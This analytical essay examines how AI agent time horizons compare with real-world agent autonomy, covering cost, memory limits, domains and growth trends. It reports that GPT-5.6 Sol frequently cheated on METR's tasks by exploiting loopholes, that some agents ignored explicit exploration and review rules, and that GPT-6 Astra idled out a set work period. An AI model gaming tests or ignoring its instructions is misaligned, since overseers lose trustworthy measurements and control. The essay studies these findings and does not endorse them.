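The largest effect of all came from a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct harness and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated there. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or using a loophole to pass without doing the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts such attempts as failures. R&D World reports what happened to the horizon under each way of counting them:

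| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement. The evaluation also wasn't wholly independent, since OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

The values are so far apart because they depend on how cheating runs are counted. Suppose that, of ten runs on 12-hour tasks, three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four cheat. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if they count as success. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are 4.5, 12 and 32 hours, a sevenfold range, compared with about 24-fold in METR's results. Leaving the cheating runs out also discards data on some of the long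 tasks needed to estimate the horizon, and the upper end of the interval for Sol then exceeds five years of work.

METR's usual rule of counting these attempts as failures is right for someone who wants the work done, because a faked result is useless to them. The rule may understate the model's ability, though, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the job properly. Counting the attempts as successes measures how good the agent is at getting past the marker, so the 270-hour figure doesn't show how large a job one could give it.

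Better test design can reduce cheating. *OWE-Bench* marked submissions in a separate environment that the agents couldn't reach. Its reviewers found attempts to exploit the task or its marking in 1.3% of 2,912 runs, and no attempt to tamper with the marking raised a score. This rate isn't directly comparable with METR's because the models and the definition of cheating differ.

### Which way the bias runs

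Test designers can get better results than users would. They fix faults in the harness, choose the harness that suits the model, and may allow budgets that few users would pay for. Fable 5.2 processed 211 million tokens per attempt on *OWE-Bench*, which costs about $105 at list prices. A firm might spend that much on an aircraft design, but probably not on fixing a routine bug.

Other test choices lower the result, such as AISI's cap, ARC Prize's use of a harness that loses earlier information, and METR's rule on cheating. In real use, an agent should also benefit from things that tests usually lack, like project instructions and a user who answers questions.

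For coding jobs of up to a few hours, the harness seems to explain little of the gap between tests and use. METR found a tie between Claude Code and its own test harness, so Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours is probably about right for Claude Code too, if the work resembles METR's tasks. This helps Anthropic's case by removing one reason to think that the test overstated what the product can do. But OpenAI's researchers also use a product, Codex, that has retained reasoning and compaction, and their agents' unaided success rates still imply a horizon of only about two hours. If tests fell short mainly because their harnesses were too simple, those agents should have done better than the tests predict, but they did far worse.

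## Cost, speed and memory as limits on run length

Few users can spend as much on an agent as a test designer can. Most have a monthly budget, a laptop that goes to sleep, and other work to do. These limits might keep runs short even when the agent could work for longer and the user trusts it to.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, the input grows throughout a run. Suppose the conversation starts at *S* tokens and each step adds *a* more, of which the model writes *o*. A run of *n* steps then costs

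$$C(n) = p_{\text{in}}\left(nS + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right) + p_{\text{out}}\,n\,o$$

where the two prices are for one input token and one output token. In a long run the squared term dominates, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost.

With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges much less to read it again. The total cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, but it is lower. Summarising keeps the conversation within a fixed size, so each step costs about the same on average and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

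Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the input price, as it has for earlier Anthropic models. The conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a quarter of them written by the model. When the conversation reaches 150,000 tokens, a summary brings it back to 10,000.

| Steps | Everything resent at full price | With caching | With summarising | With both |
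|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $24 | $3.30 | $24 | $3.30 |
| 400 | $337 | $37 | $126 | $16 |
| 1,000 | $2,043 | $212 | $323 | $41 |

Running ten times as many steps costs 84 times as much without either remedy and about 13 times as much with both. By the last step of the unsummarised thousand-step run, the conversation is also about a million tokens long, which is more than many models accept.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord reads a METR chart as showing that a human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour. At that rate, the $41 run costs as much as 20 minutes of an engineer's time, and the $2,043 run costs as much as 17 hours.

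A real bill suggests the cheaper figure is realistic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a month in which Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and now works for OpenAI, and two colleagues ran about 100 Codex agents. The agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, or about 79,000 per request. Steinberger said the bill would have been around $300,000 without Codex's faster, more expensive mode, which works out to about 4 cents per request. The example run has the same average request size and also costs 4 cents per step. The match is partly luck because Steinberger mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has its own prices. But 79,000 tokens at Opus 5.5's full input price would cost 32 cents, so most of his agents' input probably came from a cache.

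These are costs per attempt, and some attempts fail. The forum post *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* points out that a person's cost rises in proportion to the length of a task, while an agent's cost per success rises faster. On a task four times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate needs 16 attempts per success. If its failure rate instead falls as the task goes on, as fits METR's data (*k* = 0.6), it needs about five. Both figures assume independent attempts, but failures cluster on particular tasks, so an agent would never succeed at some tasks however many attempts it made.

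According to the same post, human checking costs more than computing on complex tasks. This matches the example, where an hour of checking the result costs about three times as much as the thousand-step run.

Cost is also a poor explanation for short turns. Under the formula, ten turns in one session cost about as much as one long turn with the same steps, because a person's answer doesn't shorten the conversation. The ten turns can cost more if the person is slow to reply, because providers delete cached text after minutes or hours without use. Users can save money by starting fresh sessions, but not by having the agent stop and ask.

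If each step takes ten seconds, a 42-minute turn has about 250 steps and costs about $10 under the table's assumptions. That may put off a hobbyist, but the engineer earns as much in five minutes, so something other than token costs must keep nearly all professional users below 42 minutes.

### What the longest tasks cost

The case for cost as a limit is stronger for tasks near a model's time horizon. Ord asked whether the hourly cost of agents was rising. He defined hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task as long as the model's 50% horizon, divided by that length in human hours. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR runs each model until its results stop improving and doesn't try to economise. He used a chart METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each model's horizon grew as spending on tokens increased.

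The human curve on the chart is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each agent's curve eventually flattens. Ord found the point where each model's work was cheapest per human hour, which he called the sweet spot, and compared the cost there with the cost near the top of the curve.

| | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
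| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same |

By these figures, GPT-5 needed about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Half of the attempts at the longer task would still fail. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that real-world use would therefore fall further and further behind METR's trend.

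If he is right, part of the gap between tests and use exists because deployers won't pay for work that a person does more cheaply. But he acknowledges that the chart covers few models, that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, and that some curves rise sharply at the end because a model didn't submit its answer until the last moment. He thought the OpenAI costs might be several times too high, in which case GPT-5's two-hour work would cost far less than an engineer's rate.

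Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising bills. Models may be taking on larger tasks, or they may be using more computation on tasks of the same size. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable spending on tasks of the same size. Ord's measure already allows for larger tasks because it divides by their length. But resending a growing conversation can raise the hourly cost of long tasks even if the model does no more reasoning, and better caching and summarising would reduce that part of the cost.

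Ord's comparison also assumes that an hour of work is worth the same in a long task as in a short one. *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* includes the objection that this is implausible, and that doing a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. An agent that finishes a whole job saves someone from dividing it up and checking the parts, so a deployer might reasonably pay more per hour for it.

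The main objection is that high prices don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models catch up, models reason more concisely and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

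At that pace, o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. Cost would then delay the use of each new horizon by months but not prevent it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen remarkably fast, although much of the progress at the frontier had required more expensive models.

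Epoch adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, as the small models seem more brittle on other work. If so, prices are falling more slowly for long, messy jobs than for test questions. Epoch also warned in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that a shortage of computing power was likely if current trends continued, especially for agents with long conversations. That would raise the price of the best models while everyday users moved to cheaper ones.

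### Spending when the budget is loose

OpenAI's researchers use agents with much weaker budget limits than most customers, since the company runs its own models and doesn't pay list prices. Their usage shows what people do when cost matters less. These are the values of a researcher's daily use at the prices customers pay, from OpenAI's two reports on research acceleration and TechRadar's account of the later one:

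| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a similar rate to the spending data. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's tokens cost two and a half times that per day, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost 24 times that. Tom's Hardware cites an OpenAI estimate from earlier in 2026 that Codex costs $100 to $200 per developer per month on average. At that rate, a developer would take one to two years to use as much as the median OpenAI researcher used in a day.

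The researchers seem to value frontier coding agents. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Their teams didn't have to make either cut, so these answers probably overstate what they would really give up.

Dividing the median spending by the average of 46 agent-hours a day gives about $53 per agent-hour. The real rate is likely higher, because a few heavy users probably pull the average spending well above the median. At $53 an hour, an eight-hour overnight run costs about $420, or three and a half hours of an engineer's pay. A firm that had to pay this would want a good chance of a usable result.

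Even with the loose budget, the agents still failed or needed help on most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. OpenAI's figures show researchers running many agents in parallel, but they don't show whether single turns got longer. More money clearly buys more agent work, but there is little sign so far that it removes the need for a person.

### Waiting and usage caps

Agents on long runs may also spend much of their time waiting for tests, builds or experiments. A faster model doesn't shorten those waits, and it costs more. Steinberger's faster mode raised his bill more than fourfold.

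Waiting can also raise the cost. Suppose 100 steps of the thousand-step run each wait so long for a test that the cached conversation expires. Sending the conversation again at full price then adds about $29 to the $41 bill.

Waiting time affects how much work people give an agent at once, but neither the tests nor the logs record this effect. Someone waiting for a result has reason to ask for a small piece of work and check it soon, while someone who has gone home doesn't care whether the run takes two hours or seven. Short turns may therefore be common partly because most people use agents while sitting at the computer.

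Subscription customers instead pay a fixed price and stop when their allowance runs out. Tom's Hardware reports that a $200-a-month Codex plan provides use worth roughly $5,000 to $6,000 at list prices, enough for more than 120 of the thousand-step runs a month at $41 each. Caps over shorter periods can still interrupt a long run, and cheaper plans allow much less. But the average developer's use, at $100 to $200 a month, is far below the top plan's limit, so caps probably constrain mainly the heaviest users.

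### Context, sessions, attention and failures

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, a Salesforce paper from September 2026, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues argue that most deployed agents work within one episode and leave a person to start the next. They name four things that can run out during a long job, which are the context window, the lifetime of the program or session running the agent, the interval at which a person attends, and the time until some component fails. Money is a fifth limit, since a budget of *B* pays for *B*/*c* units of work at a cost of *c* per unit.

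They built an agent to overcome all of these limits and had it reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, a way of training models with rewards. The agent worked for ten days, and a person checked on it once a day.

| What runs out | What the harness did about it | What happened in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Kept every plan, decision and result in short files | 47 context resets |
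| Session | Started a fresh session on a clock, which read the files and wrote them back | 211 wake-ups |
| Human attention | Stored the person's answers as standing decisions | 25 questions passed to the person |
| Working components | Restarted dead sessions from the last saved state | Recovery without a person |
| Budget | Gave work to cheaper models first, and to stronger ones only after it failed review twice | 86% of worker spending on the cheaper tier |

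Saving state in files matters because summaries lose information. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that compaction silently erases constraints, such as an instruction never to touch a certain database. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given instruction, the instruction would have a 70% chance of surviving the seven summaries of the thousand-step run and a 9% chance of surviving 47 resets. An instruction in a file that every new session reads avoids this compounding risk.

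A user can also have the agent summarise less often, but that costs more. If the example agent waited until its conversation reached 300,000 tokens before summarising, it would need three summaries instead of seven, and the thousand-step run would cost about $67 instead of $41.

Routing work to cheaper models makes a budget last longer. If a model at a tenth of the price could do 80% of the steps, the same money would pay for about 3.6 times as many steps. The saving shrinks when the cheaper model's work fails review and has to be redone.

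The experiment is one campaign by the system's designers, who call it an existence proof. The ten days weren't a single unaided run, because the person answered questions and kept nine decisions for themselves. The experiment does show that context and session limits are engineering problems that a harness can solve without a better model.

Memory limits affect only long work. At ten seconds a step, the example agent would first need to summarize its context after 23 minutes, while the median Claude Code turn lasts 45 seconds. A session of many short turns can still fill the context window, and a user who notices the agent forgetting things may start again or keep jobs small. Memory could therefore shorten the longest sessions, but it can't explain why a typical turn ends within a minute.

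### Agents that stop with money left

Some runs end before they reach any of these limits. In the Princeton-led experiment, both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although AI as Normal Technology reports that they could see how much they had used. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek a review, so they would probably have left a larger budget unspent too.

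A harness can prevent some early stops. In the ten-day Salesforce run, one worker agent ended its turn while the job it was watching was still running, so the machine sat idle after the job ended. Nijkamp and colleagues' system added a rule to every worker's instructions, but the failure happened again. The system then added a check that blocked workers from finishing while they had a job running, and the failure didn't recur.

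That guard worked because a program can check whether a job is still running, but there is no such check for whether a research idea is worth another day of work. A harness that kept the agent from stopping might add hours without adding progress. When GPT-6 Astra was told to work for a set period, for example, it finished early and slept until the time was up.

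## Where horizons are measured and where agents are used

Agents are better at some kinds of work than others, so a time horizon applies only to the kind it was measured on. METR's tasks are nearly all technical, but people also use agents to sort customers' requests, trade cryptocurrency and retrieve medical records. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cited estimates that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy are remote work, and that software-related tasks are an even smaller share.

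### What a horizon needs in another field

In July 2025, METR tried to extend the idea beyond software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied nearly the same formula to nine existing benchmarks. The method works only if someone knows roughly how long each task takes a person, and if agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

The times that humans take to complete the tasks are often guesses. For example, one benchmark imitates a mathematics contest that allows 180 minutes for 15 questions. A METR researcher who had sat the contest four times assumed that the contest's longest question takes five times as long as its shortest.

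METR tests the second condition with the slope *β*, which averages about 0.6 on its own tasks. It dropped a benchmark if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and solves for the horizon. One example is OSWorld, a set of small jobs on an ordinary computer desktop. According to Epoch AI, its tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, and the best system in spring 2025 scored 42.5%. If every task had the median length, that score would put the horizon at about 80 seconds, half a doubling below the median.

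METR's results for early 2025 were:

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | on a different scale | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | |

Computer use was about two years behind software. Poor tools may have caused part of the delay, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures in OSWorld. If the computer-use horizon started at one to two and a half minutes and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached between half an hour and an hour and a half by November 2026. Nobody seems to have published a measurement that would confirm this.

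Driving doesn't have the units problem that affects the other fields. A trip takes about as long whether a person or a computer drives, so human task time and run time are roughly equal, and the average time between failures works as a horizon without conversion.

The idea fails for video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If those bands stand for about one minute and 42 minutes, the log-odds of success fall by only 0.14 per doubling. A straight extrapolation reaches 50% at a video about 24 hours long, but that doesn't mean the model could do a day's work. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs about as many steps as a question about a short one. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they need to answer the question.

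A job's price is no better as a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

METR's shortcut can also give implausibly high results. With a slope of 0.6 and the middle of the engineers' reported hours, the 79% success rate in the *Buildrix* tests gives a horizon of about 165 hours, roughly four times the one-week horizon (in working hours) reported for software. The weaknesses in the engineers' reported hours probably inflate this estimate.

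### The horizons of 2026

Besides METR's series, the clearest time horizon for a single domain in 2026 is for cybersecurity. In February the UK's AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend. According to AISI, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, for example, holds only for tasks like those in its "narrow cyber suite", each of which tests a specific skill.

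AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether agents can plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company with a well-defended network and no deliberately planted way in. The agent starts on an outside machine without a login and has to recover the stored password hash of the administrator account that controls the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

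Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median run times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, 29 times the token cap AISI used for its published horizons. The 15.4 hours is how long the model ran, so converting it into a horizon would require timing skilled attackers on the same network.

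Several features of the range made the job easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had intended the agents to break into an outer machine before reaching protected systems, but a router fault let them skip that step.

For office work, law and customer service, there seem to be no published horizons from 2026, only scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design, on which the best model scored 12%. If that is a pass rate and the slope is 0.6, the model's horizon is about a tenth of the typical task's length, which would be one hour if the tasks take a person ten hours and ten hours if they take a hundred. Without human times, we can't tell from the score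 whether an agent is failing at legal work that takes a person an afternoon or a month.

### Where people use agents

The best data on where people use agents comes from Anthropic's sample of API tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. The mix has probably changed since early 2026, and customers of other companies may use agents differently.

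Because the sample counts calls, it exaggerates software's share of the jobs people hand over. If a coding job takes 100 calls, every other job takes five, and half of all calls come from coding, then only one job in 21 is coding. Software probably also leads by number of jobs, but the call counts can't establish that.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents and 20 in-depth case studies. The survey received 306 responses from 26 fields between July and October 2025, and the paper analyses the 86 that described agents in production or in a pilot. Most deployed agents were simple and worked under human supervision. The survey reached people through conferences, an online course and professional networks, so it may have missed companies that keep their agents private. It averages only about three deployed systems per field, too few to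 show which fields allow agents more freedom. It does show that close supervision was normal well beyond Claude Code, at least before the models of 2026.

In Anthropic's sample, Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk (the harm if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how far the agent acted independently instead of following explicit instructions). Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. It estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

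In the table, scores out of ten are Anthropic's autonomy ratings. Blank cells mark quantities that nobody seems to have measured. The last two columns are judgements.

| Work | Measured horizon | Observed autonomy | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | About a working week at 50% | Median turn 45 seconds; one in 1,000 over 42 minutes | Often easy, with tests | Easy before release |
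| AI research at OpenAI | About 2 hours at 50% | Help in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks | Depends on the task | Usually easy, but computing time is lost |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 80% horizon, for narrow tasks only | 8.3 out of 10 | Easy | Easy |
| Operating a computer | 1 to 2.5 minutes in early 2025 | | Usually easy | Depends on the action |
| Checking that systems are running | | 8.0 out of 10 | Easy for false alarms, hard for missed faults | Little to undo |
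| Trading cryptocurrency | | 7.7 out of 10 | Easy to see a loss, hard to judge a strategy | Impossible |
| Sorting customer service requests | | Above 6 out of 10 | Slow | Easy until someone replies |
| Retrieving medical records | | 3.2 out of 10 | Easy | Impossible after a disclosure |
| Moving reactive chemicals | | 2.9 out of 10 | Easy | Often impossible |

Only the first three rows have entries for both horizon and autonomy, and those entries are in different units, so they can't be used to tell whether the two rise together. Agents have the highest autonomy scores on jobs such as routine status checks and meeting reminders (7.6), which would take a person a few minutes each. An agent doesn't need a long horizon for this work, and people can leave it alone because the jobs are simple and a mistake does little damage. Anthropic put the risk at 1.1 for the status checks and 1.7 for the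 reminders.

Agents that handle medical records and reactive chemicals have high risk scores, 4.4 and 4.8, and little autonomy, even though these jobs aren't long. This suggests that the harm a mistake could cause limits autonomy more than the length of the job does. Cryptocurrency trading seems to contradict this, since completed trades can't be reversed, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether these trades were real.

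The pattern is weaker evidence of a trade-off between risk and autonomy than it looks, because Anthropic's list contains only the groups with the highest risk or the highest autonomy. A group that scores low on one scale must score high on the other to be listed, so the list would show a trade-off even if none existed among agents in general. Across all groups, Anthropic found that most actions were low-risk while autonomy varied widely.

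The autonomy score also reflects how much the agent has to decide, which is different from how much the user trusts it. Minor code changes are easy to check and undo, but they scored only 3 to 4 because the user had asked for a specific change, which left the agent little to decide.

Software has the longest measured horizon, and its tests and version control make work easier to check, so we can't tell from software alone which of the two matters more. Software engineers were also the first to build agents and use them at scale, according to Anthropic, and people tend to build tools for their own work. Any of these could explain why software dominates the sample.

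### A comparison inside one company

Some of these differences are absent from OpenAI's records of its own researchers, because the same people use the same models for many kinds of work. The estimated rates below come from OpenAI and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. According to EconoTimes, the highest and lowest rates are for 1 August to 18 October 2026.

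| Research task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Broader categories vary too. TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

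The difference between 79% and 25% could come from different horizons or different task lengths. If all the tasks were the same length, the horizon for monitoring would be about 16 times as long as the horizon for serving code. But if a monitoring job takes a person 15 minutes and a serving-code job takes four hours, a single horizon of a little over an hour would produce both rates. OpenAI would have to publish success rates by task type and length together to separate these explanations.

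Ease of checking doesn't seem to explain the success rates. Agents do worst on serving code, which is fairly easy to check because a faster version should still produce the same output. They do well on technical questions, where an answer can be hard to check without already knowing it, though some wrong answers may have gone unnoticed.

The rates for launching and monitoring a training run are hard to compare because a bad launch can waste a lot of expensive computing, which gives researchers good reason to step in and check the settings first. Suppose agents set up 70% of launches correctly and researchers stepped in on half of those anyway. The unaided rate would be 35%, the same as the reported rate, even though the agents got the settings right twice as often. Agents that only watch a run and report problems give researchers less reason to step in, so some of the gap between the two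 rates could come from researchers' caution about expensive launches.

The work researchers delegate further illustrates the role of checking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. Researchers give agents serving code to write, even though the agents finish only a quarter of it alone. By the checking-cost rule, this is worthwhile if instructing the agent and checking its code take less than a quarter of the time researchers would need to write it themselves. A research plan can't be checked as quickly, because researchers have to carry it out to learn whether it was good.

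Agents are weak at both planning and serving code, yet researchers delegate serving code rather than planning. If agents are much worse at planning, poor results could explain this. Otherwise, the difference supports the view that people delegate work they can check, even when the agent will probably need help.

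## Is exercised autonomy growing as fast as the time horizon?

Both the time horizon and what people delegate can change within months. If the horizon grows faster than exercised autonomy, the gap between tests and use will widen, whatever explains its present size. Naam writes that the gap is "growing larger all the time", but Anthropic's turn lengths from the winter of 2025–26 seem to have grown about as fast as the time horizon.

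The gap between time horizon and turn length can grow in hours while their ratio stays the same. Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is about four hours longer than a 42-minute turn. If both double, the difference will be about eight hours, but the horizon will still be 6.9 times as long as the turn. The ratio is more informative, because a constant ratio means that use follows the tests at a fixed delay. If both double every 3.5 months, a ratio of 6.9 corresponds to a delay of about ten months.

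Comparing growth rates also avoids much of the problem with units. Nobody knows how much human work a 42-minute turn contains, but if agents' speed relative to people stays the same, that amount grows at the same rate as turn length.

If the horizon doubles every *T*ₕ months and a measure of use doubles every *T*ᵤ months, then over *m* months the ratio between them is multiplied by

$$2^{\,m\left(\frac{1}{T_h}-\frac{1}{T_u}\right)}$$

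With doubling times of 3.5 months for the horizon and 5 months for use, for example, the ratio doubles in about a year.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's January 2026 table, based on the larger task suite, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

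The faster figures rest on fewer models. When METR first raised the possibility of a speed-up in 2024, it had six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. The post estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months and predicted a return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the recent speed to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which can't continue once such training uses a sizable share of AI companies' computing.

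The slowdown is not yet visible in the measured horizons. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes on the larger suite. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over nine months later, a seven-month doubling would have raised the horizon to 13 hours, a 131-day doubling to 24 hours and an 89-day doubling to 49 hours. METR's reported figure for recent models, about a working week, lies between the last two and implies a doubling every 3.2 months.

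A trend drawn from only two models is unreliable, though. With METR's original confidence interval for Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives anything from two to ten months. METR's trend through many models is steadier, and errors that affect every model equally don't change it.

Forecasters inside the field have also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had made her forecasts for software look much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the test suite had so few very long tasks.

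Growth has been less even at 80% success. METR's 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of about 17 months, while the 50% horizon tripled. Commenters on the forum post noticed that the two horizons had moved together until then, and some suspected that noise was inflating the recent 50% estimates. Claude Mythos Preview then reached four hours at 80%. Over the year or so from o3 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled roughly every 3.3 months.

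The speed-up also doesn't appear in every measure of capability. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and dated it to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. One measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update likewise found continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check.

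### METR's report on Anthropic

The strongest evidence that capabilities are improving even faster than before comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

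The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

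By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in Epoch's index. The index rises by 14 points a year, so the horizon would double every 4.3 months. If Anthropic had been progressing at that rate and then became 1.9 times as fast, its horizon would now double in a little over two months. At 1.4 times as fast, it would double in about three months.

METR's public chart might not show this, because it covers only public models, while the Anthropic data include unreleased ones. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

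There are several reasons to doubt that the speed has permanently doubled. METR itself warned that the index covers work that is easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam thinks much of the change came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more agent and coding tasks than Epoch's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose much less steeply, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's rate.

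Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing it could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration in capabilities. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were only beginning to matter. AI can therefore greatly accelerate capabilities while people remain closely involved in most of the work.

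### The growth of the longest turns

In Anthropic's Claude Code data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to just over 45 minutes in early January 2026, a rate of one doubling every 3.5 to 4 months. The longest turns grew about as fast as the time horizon over that period.

The result depends heavily on where the series ends. By mid-February the figure was about 42 minutes. It had grown by three-quarters of a doubling in the four and a half months since late September, which gives a doubling time of six months.

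Jellyfish Research's later data from its own customers show little lasting growth. The middle of the range for the 99.9th percentile was about 85 minutes with Opus 4.6, released in early February. Doubling every 3.5 months would have raised it to about 145 minutes by late April, but it spiked briefly and then settled near 90.

The length of the median turn stayed flat, so it has no doubling time, and the gap between it and the time horizon widens as fast as the horizon grows. Anthropic expected this stability in a product that was quickly gaining inexperienced users.

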